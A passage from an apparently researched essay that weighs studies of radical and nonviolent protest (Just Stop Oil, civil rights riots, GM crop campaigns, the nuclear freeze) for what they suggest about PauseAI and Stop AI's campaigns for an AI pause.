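That November, Just Stop Oil activists spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing the gantries above it. Social Change Lab commissioned YouGov to survey the same 1,415 people before and after the protests. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had risen also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. Each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.09 more points of support (standard error 0.03). Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues later published the study in a scientific journal as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate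 Organizations* (2024).

The share of people who supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, which Social Change Lab says is equivalent to 1.75 million people. Most of that increase can't be attributed to Just Stop Oil. Average awareness of the group rose by 0.21 points. At 0.09 points of support per point of awareness, that accounts for about 0.02 points, or a third of the 0.06-point rise in average support. COP27, a UN climate conference held at the same time, may explain the rest. Even that third is uncertain, because people who followed news of the conference probably also heard more about the protests.

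Social Change Lab replies that, in that case, people who were more aware of the protests should also have been more supportive of climate policies, and they were not. This is a reasonable answer, but it means the protests won no measurable support for the policies themselves. There were also weak signs of polarisation, with sympathetic people becoming slightly more supportive of climate policies and sceptics slightly less.

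*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) examines the group's whole three-year campaign. Just Stop Oil got more coverage in British newspapers than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth. In April 2023 its actions overshadowed a climate march at least a hundred times the size of its largest protest. But when the researchers surveyed 250 people that July, 83% had heard of the group and only 17 people could say roughly what it wanted. Just 16% of the public had a favourable view of it.

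The coverage became less useful as the group became better known. In April 2022, 19 of the 27 articles in the left-leaning *Guardian* that mentioned the group clearly stated its demand, but in June 2023 only two of 34 did. Journalists had become more interested in the disruption and in how to stop it.

Berglund and colleagues found no discernible effect of Just Stop Oil's protests on public opinion about climate change or new drilling licences. The protests may have made licensing a bigger political issue, since articles on it rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, after a surge in coverage of the group. Labour, which opposed new licences, won the 2024 election, and Just Stop Oil announced in March 2025 that it had achieved its demand and would end its disruptive protests. Nobody can say whether Labour would have taken a different position without the group.

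In July 2024, five Just Stop Oil activists received prison sentences of four to five years. In a 2023 survey, 29% of people thought prison was the right punishment for nonviolent disruptive protest, but a majority approved of the Just Stop Oil sentences when pollsters asked about them the following year.

Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab gave Transformer a more encouraging example: Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. Its tactics were unpopular, but Rogers credits it with making insulation a prominent issue, after which more moderate groups won changes in policy. Insulation had been an obscure subject that few people opposed, whereas AI is already in the news every day, so a blockade would draw less new attention to it.

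### Riots, votes and revolutions

In a 2020 study of Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972, the political scientist Omar Wasow found that counties near nonviolent protests moved towards the Democrats by 1.6 to 2.5% in presidential elections. To estimate the effect of violence, he looked at the riots that followed Martin Luther King's murder in April 1968. Rain keeps people at home, so it made riots less likely in some places for reasons unrelated to politics. By comparing wetter and drier places, Wasow estimated that the riots moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9%, probably enough to decide that year's close election.

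That range is wide, and neighbouring counties share the same weather, so the data contain fewer independent comparisons than counties. Riots do not always have this effect. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found that after the 1992 Los Angeles riot, local voters became more willing to fund public schools.

Wasow's findings on peaceful protest may be more relevant to AI than his findings on riots, since nobody has rioted over AI. Civil rights marchers gained the most when police or mobs attacked them, because newspapers then wrote about their rights instead of public order. AI protesters can't rely on getting similar coverage in San Francisco, where the police closed streets for their march.

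Krueger's view that nonviolence works better draws on a different kind of evidence. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. About 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan think this is mainly because far more people will join a peaceful campaign.

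Critics object to how Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan classified campaigns as violent or nonviolent. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley showed in 2018 that many supposedly nonviolent campaigns included riots or stone-throwing, so the comparison is between armed and unarmed movements. Peaceful movements that collapsed early may also be missing from the data. And some groups take up arms because their government is too strong for protest to work, so they might have failed without weapons too. Chenoweth has since reported that success rates after 2010 fell to about a third for nonviolent campaigns and 8% for violent ones.

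An AI moratorium would require governments to change a policy, not lose power, so these percentages are weak evidence about its chances. The point about participation probably still applies, since the ordinary citizens PauseAI hopes to attract are unlikely to join a movement they associate with firebombs.

### Genetically modified crops

In the late 1990s, European campaigners nearly halted a profitable new technology, genetically modified (GM) crops. *Go Mobilize? Lessons from GM Protests for Pausing AI* (2023), a study on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares their campaign with the one for an AI pause. The study drew on 70 to 80 hours of research into GM crops and a survey of six historians, but its lessons about AI are based on only about ten hours of research into protest movements. Its author had taken part in several AI protests.

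Powerful companies backed both technologies, and neither technology had caused an obvious disaster when the study appeared. Few Europeans had heard of genetic modification in the mid-1980s, but between 1996 and 1999 opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 51% to 81% in Greece. Several countries banned crops that the European Union had approved, and supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their products. The EU approved no new GM crops from 1999 to 2002.

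The study attributes much of this shift to trigger events, which are shocking, widely reported incidents that suddenly make people see a problem. The main ones were the mad cow disease crisis and the arrival of GM crops in March 1996, and the cloning of Dolly the sheep in February 1997. None of them showed that GM food was dangerous, which distinguishes them from warning shots, which reveal a real danger. Campaigners can't schedule either kind of event, but they can have an organisation ready to use one, as PauseAI also plans to do.

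The Hugging Face attack was a warning shot, but it has prompted only a weak response so far. The marches that followed drew hundreds of people, and the clearest reaction came from inside the AI companies.

European activists also destroyed GM crops in the field. Extra security for one British trial cost £180,000, and the number of European field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. The study presents the destruction as successful direct action. But companies also had less reason to test crops that the EU had stopped approving, so the destruction may explain only part of the fall.

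Even so, the study advises AI campaigners against sabotaging the chip supply. Violence would put off potential members of a young movement. Governments consider chips strategically important and would probably crack down hard, with little public sympathy for the saboteurs. A chip shortage might not change AI companies' plans either, because the companies are not building frontier models for short-term profit. The study speculates in passing that sabotage by insiders might work better, but the first two objections would apply to insiders too.

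Parts of the comparison are out of date. According to the study, the main obstacle to a pause was the lack of political allies, but Congress now has bills that would impose one. The study also described biotechnology companies as having lobbied harder than AI companies, which is doubtful now that funds such as Leading the Future support the AI industry's preferred candidates. A more lasting difference is that France could ban a crop without fearing that doing so would give China a decisive military advantage.

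A reader of the study complained that experts overwhelmingly regard Europe's restrictions on GM crops as a mistake. The author agreed that Europe had over-regulated the crops and that there is a scientific consensus that they are safe. Protest can therefore hold back a technology for decades even when the fears about it are unfounded, which should worry anyone who thinks an AI pause might never end.

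### The nuclear freeze

It is hard to measure how much a protest changes government policy. *Efficacy of AI activism have we ever said no*, a companion to the GM study, offers an informed guess that protests raised the chance of Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons by 5 to 15 percentage points. The effect of the American freeze campaign of the 1980s is no easier to assess.

Irreplaceable tells supporters that after the campaign's Central Park march on 12 June 1982, "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". The sequence of events does not support this. President Reagan had already proposed talks on reducing long-range missiles that May. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate rejected one that October. In November the United States began installing new missiles in Europe, and the Soviet Union walked out of the talks on those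 weapons. Historians often count 1983 among the most dangerous years of the Cold War. Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states in 1984, and the two countries never adopted a freeze.

The campaign may have had a slower effect. The historian Lawrence Wittner argues that the freeze movement and the huge protests in Europe pushed Reagan towards negotiation. In 1987 he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to eliminate a class of missiles. Others give more credit to Gorbachev, to the Soviet Union's economic problems or to Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons. Berglund and colleagues cite research on American environmental, antinuclear and peace movements which found that protest rarely changed policy without favourable public opinion and political allies, but could contribute when it had both. The freeze movement had both but did not get what it asked for.

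The campaign also included civil disobedience. Two days after the march, police in New York arrested more than 1,600 people for blocking the entrances to the UN missions of nuclear powers. The campaign is therefore a poor test of whether lawful protest works better than civil disobedience.

### Reactions to protests against AI

There is little direct evidence on how people react to protests against AI. The best available comparison comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026), which reports surveys of Americans from before and after the two April attacks. The first ended in March 2026, and the second ran from 16 June to 19 July. Opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%, while views of AI and demand for regulation held steady.

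If the attacks had caused a large backlash against limits on AI, demand for regulation would probably have fallen. Other events in those months could easily have hidden a small backlash. The reported figures are not about the attacks themselves, so they don't show whether people now trust PauseAI less.

*The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* (Duffy, 2026) reports that some internet users called the person who attacked Altman's home a hero. The Stanford sociologist Doug McAdam told Duffy that it was "not unusual" for such movements to produce a radical flank. Neither observation shows what the wider public thought.

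PauseAI may be too little known, and too easily confused with Stop AI, to benefit from a radical flank. Social Change Lab thinks radical flanks may help most in large movements, where people can easily tell radicals from moderates. Few people know either group, their names are similar, and both supported the July march in San Francisco. The man accused of attacking Altman's home had used both groups' forums.

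None of these studies measured how a blockade affects sympathetic employees of the company it targets. The GM study notes that its protesters had no such allies to lose inside the biotechnology company Monsanto.

Researchers could test much of this fairly cheaply. They could show some people news coverage of Stop AI's blockade and, a week later, coverage of PauseAI's march, then compare their views with those of people who saw only the march coverage. The comparison would show whether PauseAI is better off with Stop AI or without it. The week's delay would give people time to confuse the two groups. Running the same experiment with AI company employees would show whether a blockade turns them against a pause.
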